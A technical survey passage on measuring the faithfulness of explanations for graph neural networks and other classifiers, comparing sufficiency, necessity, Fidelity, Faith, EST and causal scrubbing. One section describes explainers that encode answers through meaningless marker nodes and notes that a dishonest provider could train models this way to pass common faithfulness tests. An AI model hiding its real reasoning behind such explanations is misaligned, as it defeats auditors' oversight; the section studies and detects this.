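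The correction doesn't account for size either. An evaluator needs to compare the explanation with a random selection of the same size. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* for GNNs that produce an explanation along with each prediction. They tested sufficiency by deleting everything outside the explanation, and random subgraphs did at least as well as the model's own explanation in 3 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. On MUTAG, one model's explanations and random subgraphs of the same size both had a perfect score of 0.00 on a related measure of how much the predicted probabilities change.

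*From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) includes a random set of nodes and the explained node alone as baselines. The second baseline is a useful check for citation networks, where a paper's own words may be enough to determine its subject.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons rank different explainers first, partly because they measure different things. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses the measure closest to the agreement score. It keeps the edges, shuffles the features of the unselected nodes within each graph, and averages the predicted probabilities over ten shuffles. The paper's own method, APEX, preserved the prediction better than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GradCAM, FlowX and Integrated Gradients. However, shuffling within a graph leaves its overall mix of features nearly unchanged, so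 the predictions of a model that mostly adds up the features would hardly change, and every explanation would score well.

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* tests seven explainers on ten datasets with two types of GNN. It scores them by Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−, in percentage points. The paper's own method, SeeExplainer, scores highest in all 20 cases, from 39 to 96, while GNNExplainer scores between −0.2 and 30. But the explanations being compared differ in size. The scores are averages over five sparsity levels, and SeeExplainer's score is almost exactly the same at each level because it has no size setting. The other explainers must produce explanations of several sizes, some of which may not suit them.

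Gradient-based methods look much better in these newer studies than they did in 2021. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), gradient × input and Integrated Gradients reached the model's decision boundary by changing the fewest elements, whereas in 2021 gradient × input had scored no higher than the empty set on Cora. GNNExplainer's results varied between runs, and the 2026 paper advises running it several times before relying on its output. Proszewska and Siddharth compared explanations of a GIN's predictions with the houses and rings planted in the graphs. The overlap (shared nodes as a fraction of all nodes in either set) was 0.50 for Integrated Gradients and 0.25 for GNNExplainer. On MUTAG, both scored 0.77.

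These results make the 2021 ranking hard to defend as a general ranking of explainers, especially since it depended on leaving the gradient masks soft. They don't contradict the 2021 scores themselves, because changing elements until the prediction flips is closer to a test of necessity.

How much a few inputs can explain also depends on the dataset. *GRAFT* (2026) selects 20 features for a whole dataset and measures the share of the GNN's accuracy that remains when the others are set to zero. It calls this share Fid−, although here higher is better. The share was 0.64 to 0.90 on citation and co-authorship networks, but only 0.20 to 0.35 on two networks of Wikipedia pages. The paper concludes that GNNs rely mainly on links in the Wikipedia networks, but it also notes that zero may be a poor replacement value for those networks' features, which could account for part of the difference.

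### What to report with a score

An agreement score is hard to interpret or reproduce without the following details:

- **Replacement values:** where they come from, and whether the evaluator draws them separately, as whole rows or by shuffling.
- **Samples:** the number of fillings per explanation, the number of predictions explained, and whether the fillings are new or the search already used them.
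- **Set size:** the number of nodes and features held fixed, preferably with the score of a random set of the same size.
- **Empty-set score:** measured on the same predictions with the same replacement values.
- **Mask rule:** how soft weights became a selected set, and whether the evaluator chose the rule before seeing the scores.

On Cora with a GCN, Zorro's explanations have an average fidelity of 0.97 over 300 nodes, compared with 0.15 for the empty set. Each score uses 100 random fillings of the other inputs, drawn from the feature columns. The explanations are hard masks that typically keep 5 nodes and 15 words. The paper does not report the score of a random set of that size.

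## Sufficiency without necessity, and tests that disagree

A selected set can have an agreement score of 1 even though changing it makes no difference to the prediction. Such a set is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. In the earlier example f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), with the input (1,1,1), the set {x1} scores 1. But if x1 changes to 0 and the other two bits keep their values, f still returns 1, because x2 and x3 are both 1. The set {x2, x3} also scores 1, and changing its values makes no difference as long as x1 stays at 1.

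The same happens whenever two sufficient sets have no inputs in common. Any change to the first set leaves the second intact, and the second guarantees the prediction.

### Several explanations for one prediction

Funke and colleagues looked for such cases with the recursive variant of Zorro, which found between 2 and 10 explanations for about half of the 300 nodes. When it finds an explanation that reaches τ = 0.85, it starts two new searches. One drops the selected features from those available but keeps all the available nodes, and the other drops the selected nodes but keeps all the available features. Each new search branches in the same way. A branch ends when its available elements can't reach the threshold even if all of them are selected.

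All four types of GNN had nodes with several explanations. Funke and colleagues call these explanations disjoint, meaning they share no entries of the feature matrix. Two explanations can include the same paper if they use different words from it, or the same word if it comes from different papers. The pseudocode doesn't prevent the two branches from selecting some of the same entries, so ten explanations for one node may not all be disjoint. But every node with at least two explanations has a disjoint pair, because each new search avoids the entries selected by the search that started it.

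The second explanation in such a pair reaches an agreement score of 0.85 while the entries in the first take random values. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need the first explanation, but it isn't proof. A necessity test keeps all the other entries at their original values, and holding more inputs fixed can lower the score.

These results make the phrase "the reason for the prediction" misleading, because an explainer that returns one set has found only one reason, and a different search might have found another. Suppose Zorro explains a paper's classification as "neural networks" by five of its words, but the words in a cited paper would also have been enough. A developer who deletes the five words to correct a mistake may see no change in the prediction. Funke and colleagues describe disjoint explanations as separate pieces of evidence for the same decision, and they expect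 to find many more explanations if overlap is allowed.

### Measuring necessity

A necessity test changes the selected inputs and keeps the rest. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues defined such a test for text in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which human annotators marked the passages that support each answer. If s is the probability of the originally predicted class and R is the set of selected words, their two measures are

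sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

Lower sufficiency values and higher comprehensiveness values are better. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. It gives 0.85 for the selected words alone and 0.80 for the rest of the review. Sufficiency is 0.05, which is good, but comprehensiveness is only 0.10, because the rest of the review supports the same prediction.

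Fidelity+ is the equivalent of comprehensiveness for graphs:

Fidelity+(S) = p_y(G) − p_y(G∖S).

A second version is 1 if deleting S changes the predicted class and 0 if it doesn't.

Explanations that are equally sufficient can differ in necessity. Rathee and colleagues tested explanations of a GCN's predictions on film reviews. Plain gradients and GradCAM, a related method that also uses the network's internal activations, both had a sufficiency of 0.02, but comprehensiveness was 0.39 for plain gradients and 0.29 for GradCAM. They infer that GradCAM left out important parts of the reviews. GNNExplainer had a comprehensiveness of −0.01, so deleting the nodes it selected made the model slightly more confident.

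Funke and colleagues object that the full input always gets the highest possible Fidelity+, but this isn't quite true of the version that compares classes. With every feature set to zero, their GCN still predicts the original class for 22% of the nodes tested on Cora, and for those nodes even the full input has a Fidelity+ of 0. They also object that some of these tests assume there is no other sufficient set outside the explanation. They direct this at Fidelity−, the deletion test for sufficiency, but it applies to Fidelity+, which depends on what the model does without the explanation.

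Bassan and colleagues define a version of necessity that uses resampling. Their contrastive probability is

Pr(f(z) ≠ f(x) | z_C = x_C),

where C is the complement of S. The evaluator holds the unselected inputs fixed, resamples the selected ones, and counts how often the prediction changes. This is the same as 1 minus the agreement score of the complement, so anyone who can estimate one can estimate the other. The set {x1} has a contrastive probability of 0 because its complement, {x2, x3}, has an agreement score of 1.

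Bassan and colleagues also give a strict version, in which a set is contrastive if at least one change to it alters the prediction. They present this as the case where the contrastive probability is 1, but for discrete inputs any probability above 0 meets this definition. The probability can't reach 1 if resampling sometimes returns the original values.

### Combining sufficiency and necessity

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, combine the two properties in one number. Let u be the probability that changing the complement changes the predicted class, and v the probability that changing the explanation does. In the version that counts changes of class, the measures are

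Suf = exp(−u), Nec = 1 − exp(−v),

Faith = 2 × Suf × Nec/(Suf + Nec).

Faith is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values and is 0 if Nec is 0. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* uses the same formulas and states that Nec is 1 when every change to the explanation changes the prediction. But the formula gives 1 − 1/e in that case, or about 0.63, so Faith can't exceed about 0.77.

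With fair coin flips as replacements, the three-bit example gives these values:

| Selected set | Agreement score | Contrastive probability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {x2, x3} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {x1, x2} | 1 | 1/4 | 0.36 |
| {x1, x2, x3} | 1 | 3/8 | 0.48 |

The two subset-minimal sufficient sets get the worst possible score, and the full input gets the best. Adding x2 to {x1} doesn't change sufficiency, but it raises necessity because either bit alone keeps the output at 1, so the output can change only if both bits do. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that, in general, an explanation has nonzero necessity exactly when it shares at least one element with every subset-minimal sufficient set.

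### A classifier that detects any edge

The same paper applies this rule to a classifier that returns 1 if a graph has at least one edge. In a graph with 100 edges, any single edge is fully sufficient, because the classifier returns 1 whatever happens to the other 99. But the output changes only if all 100 edges are deleted, so necessity is 0 unless the explanation contains every edge.

The scores also depend on how the evaluator perturbs the graph. If it deletes all the selected edges at once, using the whole graph as the explanation gets the highest possible Faith score, 0.77. If it deletes each selected edge independently with 50% probability, the chance of deleting all 100 is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so even the whole graph has almost no necessity.

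Requiring both properties rules out every explanation except the whole graph, which tells a reader nothing about how the classifier works. A second classifier makes the problem clearer. Suppose it returns 1 only if a graph has at least 100 edges. For the same 100-edge graph, the smallest sets are:

| Classifier | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest set whose deletion changes the prediction | Smallest set with both properties |
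|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 edge | any one edge | all 100 edges | all 100 edges |
| At least 100 edges | all 100 edges | any one edge | all 100 edges |

The combined requirement gives the same explanation for two very different classifiers. Reporting the smallest sufficient set separately from the smallest necessary set distinguishes them.

The requirement also produces odd explanations in less extreme cases. If a classifier detects triangles and a graph has two separate ones, the smallest set with both properties is one whole triangle and a single edge of the other. If the graph has only one triangle, that triangle is sufficient and deleting it changes the prediction, so asking for both properties is reasonable. But an evaluator usually doesn't know in advance whether a prediction has one sufficient set or several, and Zorro's results suggest that several are common. Scoring sufficiency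 and necessity separately avoids assuming either. A sufficiency score of 1 and a necessity score of 0 then show that the explanation is enough by itself and that the model makes the same prediction without it.

A single edge is still an incomplete account of the any-edge classifier. If an evaluator deletes everything outside the explanation, one edge with its two end nodes explains that classifier and one that returns 1 if every node has a neighbour equally well. If the other nodes remain, the two classifiers can need different explanations. In a triangle, keeping one edge guarantees a 1 from the any-edge classifier, but the every-node classifier needs two edges so that the third node also has a neighbour. According to the 2025 conference summary of *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, such minimal explanations may leave out some of the reasons for a prediction, or be the same even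 when the reasons differ.

### Explanations padded with irrelevant edges

Azzolin and colleagues show that Fidelity+, a necessity test, doesn't penalise an explainer for adding irrelevant edges to the relevant ones. Suppose ten nodes form a line and a one-layer GNN classifies the first node. Only the edge to the second node can affect the prediction. An explanation with that edge alone has the same Fidelity+ as one with all nine edges, because deleting either explanation cuts the first node off from its only neighbour. Robust Fidelity+, which deletes each selected edge with a fixed probability, has the same defect, because the chance of deleting the relevant edge doesn't depend on how many other edges the explanation contains.

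They solve this by deleting a fixed number b of the selected edges at random. If only one of n selected edges is relevant, the chance of deleting it is b/n. With b = 1, this chance is 1 for the short explanation and 1/9 for the padded one. They set b as a share of the average number of edges per graph in the dataset, so it doesn't vary with the size of the individual graph or explanation.

They tested this with GSAT, a GNN that produces edge weights along with its predictions, on artificial graphs with planted patterns. When the explanation grew from the top 30% of the edges to the top 90%, robust Fidelity+ rose only from 18 to 21 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the new measure fell from 54 to 34. The new measure penalises padding, but a low value is harder to interpret because it can result either from irrelevant edges or from another sufficient set outside the explanation. For the any-edge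 classifier, the new measure is 0 for every explanation of a graph with more than b edges.

### Measures that rank models differently

Two measures of the same property can also disagree. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, changing only the distribution of perturbations can change a sufficiency or necessity score by as much as its range allows. They conclude that nobody can interpret such a score without knowing how it was computed. A bank that certifies its own explanations, for example, should have to disclose how it computed the scores.

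To see whether this matters in practice, they compared LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three GNNs that select a subgraph and use it to make the prediction. The first test of sufficiency swapped in complements from other graphs and removed random edges. The second only removed a fixed number of edges from the complement. They ran both tests on graphs like the training data and on graphs from a different distribution. The scores are averages over five training runs, with their spread:

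| Graphs | Model | Swapping and deletion | Deletion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| Like the training data | GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 |
| Like the training data | CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 |
| Different distribution | LECI | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| Different distribution | GSAT | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| Different distribution | CIGA | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

The top two models change places in both halves of the table, but their scores differ by only 2 or 3 points. That is often less than the spread between runs, so the experiment is weak evidence that the ranking really changed. The rise in GSAT's score from 78 to 84 is clearer. The proof shows that large disagreements are possible, but this experiment doesn't show how common they are.

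*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of explanation methods, cites Tomsett and colleagues, who found in 2020 that several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with one another. A method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked last on another. The review recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two explanations when the measures favour different ones.

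### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to make that choice by breaking a measure into three parts: the altered inputs it compares with the original, a rule for assessing the model's response to each altered input, and a way of combining the assessments. They describe eight existing measures in this form, including the first four below. The agreement score also fits this scheme.

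| Measure | Comparison inputs | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | only the selected words | how little the score falls | none, as there is one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | everything except the selected words | how far the score falls | none, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | squared error of the change predicted by the importance values | average |
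| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of inputs replaced | fall in the score, paired with the set's total importance | correlation |
| Agreement score | unselected inputs resampled | 1 if the class stays the same, otherwise 0 | average |

The scheme covers tests of a fixed model. ROAR, which retrains the model, falls outside it.

An example with four inputs shows how far the choice can matter. The model's score is 20 on the original input, and replacing the inputs one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations assign different importance values, and each selects the two inputs that it ranks highest:

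| Importance values | Selected inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of replacing any single input, but its two selected inputs preserve only 1 of the 20 points by themselves.

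Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to an ambiguity in the explanations. A list of words can mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough for it. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but nobody can check its accuracy before deciding what it means. On their account, the intended use has to settle the meaning. This includes what the explanation is supposed to explain, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves.

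### What a loan refusal should tell the applicant

Their main case is the US bank's procedure for choosing the reasons in a credit refusal notice. The procedure, which comes from researchers at Wells Fargo, groups the model's inputs into factors, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the approved profile's score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

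Shanklin and colleagues see good reasons to use an approved profile, but they prefer one close to the approval threshold because the notice should help applicants see where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its worked example uses a more favourable one, with each input at its 75th percentile.

The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit checks add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and credit checks. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of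 the applicant's credit use is wrong, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree about this notice too. Replacing factors with the values of the approved profile lowers the log odds as follows:

| Reasons named | Fall when the named factors are replaced | Fall when the other factors are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, credit checks | 5.5 | 4 |
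| Short history, late payments | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 5.5 |

The bank's notice names the best pair of factors for sufficiency, because replacing the other factors lowers the log odds by only 4. A notice naming late payments and one of the two interacting factors is better for necessity, because replacing those two lowers the log odds by 7. The second notice is more useful to an applicant who wants to improve the application.

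Measuring each factor's effect individually doesn't always work. Suppose the model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to have any effect. This is the any-edge problem with two edges. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat interactions, and say that a lender who uses Shapley values has to explain why dividing joint effects serves the purposes of the notice.

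### The hope for a single measure

Funke and colleagues introduced RDT-Fidelity to combine validity, sparsity and stability in "a single measure". But it doesn't measure sparsity, since an explanation that selects the full input scores 1, and it doesn't test necessity. A year later, they argued in their BAGEL benchmark that no single measure of faithfulness works for every dataset and type of explanation. Azzolin and colleagues' harmonic mean also gives a single number, but they say it means little without the settings used to compute it. They also prove that, for some GNNs, perfectly faithful explanations are uninformative.

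Better measurement can remove some disagreements. Two evaluators estimating the same agreement score may get different results because they drew too few samples or approximated the replacement distribution differently. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such errors occur and that some choices of replacement values may be among them.

But in the three-bit example, exact counting gives {x1} an agreement score of 1 and a contrastive probability of 0, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Both numbers are correct, because the agreement score measures whether x1 was enough for the prediction and the contrastive probability measures whether changing x1 would have altered it.

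## What a high score says about the model's reasoning

Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive, an explainer selects the words "not" and "bad", and the agreement score is 0.97. A reader could draw three conclusions from this:

- The prediction is stable. It usually stays "positive" when these two words are fixed and the others change.
- The model uses the two words.
- The model uses them as the reader supposes, for example by recognising that "not" reverses the meaning of "bad".

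The score measures stability directly, but only for the replacement distribution the evaluator chose. If the evaluator replaces all the other words at random, the 0.97 applies to texts that are mostly nonsense. If the evaluator uses only real reviews that contain both words, it applies to those reviews.

Comparing the score with that of the empty set can show whether the model uses the words. When fixed values, independent draws or whole rows replace the other inputs, a set of inputs that the model ignores scores the same as the empty set. So if the empty set scores 0.5, a score of 0.97 shows that the model depends on at least one of the two words, though not necessarily both. The evaluator can test "not" by dropping it from the set. A clear change in the score shows that the model depends on "not", but the model may depend on it even if the score stays the same, because "bad" may be sufficient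 alone. This reasoning doesn't work with conditional draws, as the copied-feature example showed.

The score doesn't support the conclusion about how the model uses the words, because the test keeps both words in place in every run. One model might reverse the sentiment of whatever follows "not", while another might have learned "not bad" as a fixed phrase of praise. Both could score 0.97. They might classify a review differently if "not terrible" replaced "not bad", but the test never produces such a review.

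| Replacement values | Is the prediction stable? | Does the model depend on the set? | Does it use the set as supposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed value | shown for that value only | shown if the score is above the empty set's | not shown |
| Independent draws | shown for mostly unrealistic inputs | shown if the score is above the empty set's | not shown |
| Whole rows | shown for mixtures of two real inputs | shown if the score is above the empty set's | not shown |
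| Conditional draws | shown for realistic inputs | not shown | not shown |

### Two programs with the same outputs

Even "depends on" describes the model's outputs, not its internal steps. Suppose two programs compute the earlier function f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), and both receive the input (1,1,1). Program A reads x1 first and returns 1 immediately if x1 is 1. Program B reads x2 and x3 first, returns 1 immediately if both are 1, and otherwise reads x1.

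On this input, program A reads only x1, and program B reads only x2 and x3. But the programs return the same output for all eight possible inputs, so every set of variables has the same agreement score for both. The set {x1} scores 1 for both programs, although it is an exact explanation only for program A, since program B never reads x1.

Any two models with identical outputs also get equal agreement scores for every selected set and every replacement distribution, because the formula contains only the model's outputs. Taking more samples can't distinguish them, and neither can measuring distortion or necessity. Neural networks don't usually stop early as these programs do, but they can also compute the same function in different ways. One network could have a hidden unit for x2 AND x3, while another could compare the input with a stored list of the five patterns that return 1.

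Whether an explanation needs to describe the model's internal computation depends on the explanation's purpose. A loan applicant who wants to know which changes would lead to approval needs to know only how the model behaves, but a developer who plans to remove part of a network needs to know what that part computes.

To test claims about a network's mechanism, researchers can resample its activations, the values it computes internally, instead of its inputs. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the tester starts from a hypothesis about what each part of the network computes. If one unit supposedly detects even numbers, the tester replaces its activation for one even number with its activation for another. Activations that supposedly don't matter are replaced with those from random inputs. The better the hypothesis, the more of its performance the network should keep. A small network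 that checks whether parentheses are balanced kept 72% of its performance under a detailed hypothesis. Redwood Research acknowledge that the test can't separate two features that always occur together, and that a false hypothesis can pass. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) adds that the method is impractical for complicated hypotheses, because the number of paths through the network grows exponentially. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that scores for circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly produce a behaviour, also depend on how the tester replaces activations. Even the circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which come from networks designed to be easier to understand, don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing.

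### When only the whole input is perfectly faithful

For some models, an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still tell the reader nothing. In their 2025 paper on faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues prove this for injective GNNs, which never give the same output for two different inputs. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output and every change to the explanation does. The theorem assumes that

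- there are two classes,
- the GNN has L layers and is injective,
- the test can delete or alter parts of the graph but can't add nodes or edges,
- the test compares the model's probabilities, and
- for predictions about single nodes, each layer combines information only from neighbouring nodes.

Under these conditions, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is everything within L steps of the node. For a prediction about a whole graph, the only one is the whole graph.

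The proof follows from injectivity. If an explanation leaves out an edge that can send information to the output, deleting that edge changes the network's input, so the probabilities must change, even if only slightly. The explanation is therefore not sufficient. If it includes something too far away to affect the output, changing that part has no effect, so not every part of the explanation is necessary. Only the full region that can affect the output passes both tests. Such an explanation is uninformative because anyone can identify this region by counting the layers, without looking at what the network has learned.

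The theorem doesn't cover a score that compares only predicted classes. Azzolin and colleagues note that a change in confidence doesn't always change the most likely class. A small model shows how much difference this makes. For three bits, let

t = 4x1 + 2x2 + x3,

and let the probability of class 1 be 1/(1 + exp(3.5 − t)). The eight possible inputs give eight different totals from 0 to 7, so the model is injective. It predicts class 1 whenever t is at least 4, which happens exactly when x1 = 1.

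For the input (1,1,1), the probability is 0.97. Changing x2 and x3 to 0 lowers it to 0.62, so only the full input is strictly faithful if one compares probabilities. But the class stays the same whatever x2 and x3 are, and always changes when x1 does, so {x1} is strictly faithful if one compares classes, and its agreement score is 1. The explanation also depends on the model's weights, and would be {x2} if x2 had a weight of 4 and x1 a weight of 2.

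RDT-Fidelity compares classes, so this result doesn't apply to it. A test that compares probabilities can also avoid the result by tolerating small changes, as Macdonald and colleagues do with their distortion limit. If the test is allowed to add nodes and edges, it could add a pattern typical of the other class, and there might then be no strictly faithful explanation at all.

Self-explaining GNNs can also avoid the problem. In these networks, one part selects a subgraph and a second part predicts from it. If the selection stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and the second part uses only that subgraph, a small subgraph can be strictly faithful even when the second part is injective.

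Common designs don't fully achieve this separation. Many give unselected edges a small weight instead of zero, so some of their information still gets through. Azzolin and colleagues tried to block this information. Weighting the final summary of the graph by the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons, but setting the unselected weights to zero cut the accuracy of GSAT, a self-explaining design, from 92% to 53% on one dataset.

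### Explanations that encode the answer

Azzolin and colleagues (2026) show a more basic failure, in which a self-explaining GNN predicts perfectly while every explanation consists of nodes that carry no information about the class.

In one example, a graph of red and blue nodes belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, connected to nothing. Since both appear in every graph, neither helps to predict the class. Suppose the selecting part of the network counts the red and blue nodes itself, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The predicting part only has to learn to predict class 1 for violet and class 0 for green.

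The network's predictions are always right, but the explanation shows the user a violet node as the reason. One part of the network uses the choice between a green and a violet node as a code to pass the answer to the other part. The real reason, the count of red and blue nodes, doesn't appear in the explanation. Another network trained on the same data could use the opposite code, with green for class 1.

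Training can favour this outcome because it usually rewards correct predictions and penalises large explanations. The code produces no errors and selects a single node, the smallest possible explanation if the network must select something. In a design called SMGNN, each selected node adds the same amount to the penalty, so an explanation with 11 red and blue nodes would have 11 times the penalty of the violet node alone.

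Azzolin and colleagues prove that the code reaches the lowest possible loss in five designs, including GSAT and SMGNN. The proof assumes that the network selects each node fully or not at all, and that every graph contains one marker node for each class. A second theorem extends the result to uninformative subgraphs that are no larger than the correct explanation. Both theorems show that such solutions exist and achieve a training loss at least as good as the correct explanation's, but training may still produce a better explanation.

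Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, also find that pressure to keep explanations small can make them less reliable. They ran self-explaining GNNs a second time on their own explanations and found that the importance of some edges changed. With a stronger size penalty in SMGNN, even edges in the planted patterns began to change in importance. Accuracy fell from 95–97% at weak penalties to 81% at the strongest.

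### How the usual measures missed them

To test faithfulness measures on explanations known to be wrong, Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained accurate models to produce them, which a dishonest provider could also do to hide the use of a protected attribute. Each measure could try up to 50 altered versions of a graph, and it rejected the explanation if any of them failed the test. For a sufficiency measure, this means that the prediction changed. The table gives the percentage of wrong explanations that each measure rejected, as a range over three network designs:

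| Data | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− | Suf (swaps the complement) | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Handwritten digits | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG molecules | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

Robust Fidelity− deletes only edges, which doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes. Fidelity− keeps only the explanation. If the explanation is the green node, there is no blue majority and the network still predicts class 0, so the explanation passes. The poor result for Suf on these graphs is surprising, because a complement from another graph should often change the majority.

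Necessity measures are also unreliable here. Fidelity+ rejected only 4% to 5% of the wrong explanations for MUTAG. Deleting the marker node can disrupt the code and change the prediction, which makes the node look necessary.

EST, the extension sufficiency test that Azzolin and colleagues propose, isn't limited to one kind of deletion. It considers every graph G′ that contains the explanation R and is itself part of the original graph G:

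EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G,

where f is the whole network and d is a distance between two outputs. A high value means that the explanation is not sufficient. Suppose a graph has 7 blue and 4 red nodes, and the explanation is the violet node. One possible G′ leaves out four of the blue nodes. Red is then in the majority, so the selecting part switches to green and the prediction changes to class 0. This single case is enough to reject the explanation.

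There are too many such graphs to try them all, so EST samples them. It rejected at least about half of the wrong explanations in every setting. With more samples, its rejection rate rose to about 65% in one comparison, while the other measures levelled off at about 17% or didn't improve.

EST uses the largest change, whereas the agreement score uses an average, so they can rate the violet node differently. If an evaluator deletes each of the 11 red and blue nodes with a probability of 10%, blue keeps its majority in 98% of cases, which would give the violet node an agreement score of 0.98. But in 50 such samples, the chance that at least one changes the prediction is 59%. Resampling the colours would expose the problem even with an average. If every red or blue node got a random colour, the prediction would stay the same only half the time, even with the violet node fixed.

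The stricter test, EST, can reject a good explanation because G′ may be unlike the training data and change the prediction for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this as the safer error. EST also can't detect explanations that are too large. GSAT returned the whole graph as the explanation for the sentences, and EST rejected none of these explanations.

Networks tuned to give small explanations also gave wrong ones without being deliberately trained to. On the red and blue graphs, EST rejected 59% to 87% of the explanations from three designs with accuracies of at least 98%, while Fidelity− rejected 12% to 54%. On the digits, SMGNN had an accuracy of 87% but often highlighted the background, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT highlighted the digits, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its built-in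 explanations are sound.

### Tiny sets of meaningless pixels

An explanation made of background pixels can still be correct, because the model may rely on the background. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) study image classifiers that make confident predictions from pixels that look meaningless to people. They call this overinterpretation.

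They used the search for sufficient input subsets on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For each image, they kept the 5% of pixels that the search removed last, about 51 of 1,024, and set the rest to zero, which is the average value in these images. They then measured the accuracy of the original networks, and of new networks trained only on such images:

| Network | Original, full images | Original, selected 5% | Original, random 5% | New, selected 5% | New, random 5% |
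|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people who tried to classify the same kind of images were right 19% of the time. On ImageNet, a network reached 90% confidence with an average of only 9% of an image. The pixels were often near the border. In a photograph of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

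One reading of these results is that the explanations failed. The networks never saw images with 95% of the pixels blanked out during training, so their answers may reflect how they respond to strange inputs rather than how they classify photographs. The search makes this more likely because it selects whichever pixels keep the confidence high. Consistent with this reading, the pixels selected for one ResNet18 worked poorly for other networks. The original network classified 94.8% of the reduced images correctly, but a second ResNet18 trained from a different random start classified only 25.8% correctly.

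Carter and colleagues reply that new networks can learn the task from the selected pixels alone, so the pixels must contain real information about the class. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search had access to the full image and chose the pixels that best supported the original network's prediction. The choice of pixels can therefore encode that prediction, much as the choice between a green and a violet node does. A new network that learned this code would be about as accurate as the original, which matches the table. Random pixels are better evidence because their selection can't encode the prediction. New networks trained on them reach an accuracy of 50% to 54%, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so scattered pixels do contain real information about the class, though much less than the selected ones appeared to.

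The other reading is that the explanations are accurate and the models are flawed. Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies on meaningless patterns, a faithful explanation has to show them, and an explainer biased toward sensible-looking regions would mislead its users. They mention a cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer. An explanation that highlighted the ruler would look wrong but accurately show what the classifier relied on.

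Some of their results fit this reading better. The sufficient sets were smaller for misclassified images, even though the networks were less confident about those images, which would normally make the sets larger. Randomly blanking out 20% of the pixels during training and testing made the sets larger and raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 5 to 6 points, which suggests that relying on small patterns was a real weakness. But such training also makes blanked-out pixels more familiar to the network, so larger sets would also follow from the first reading.

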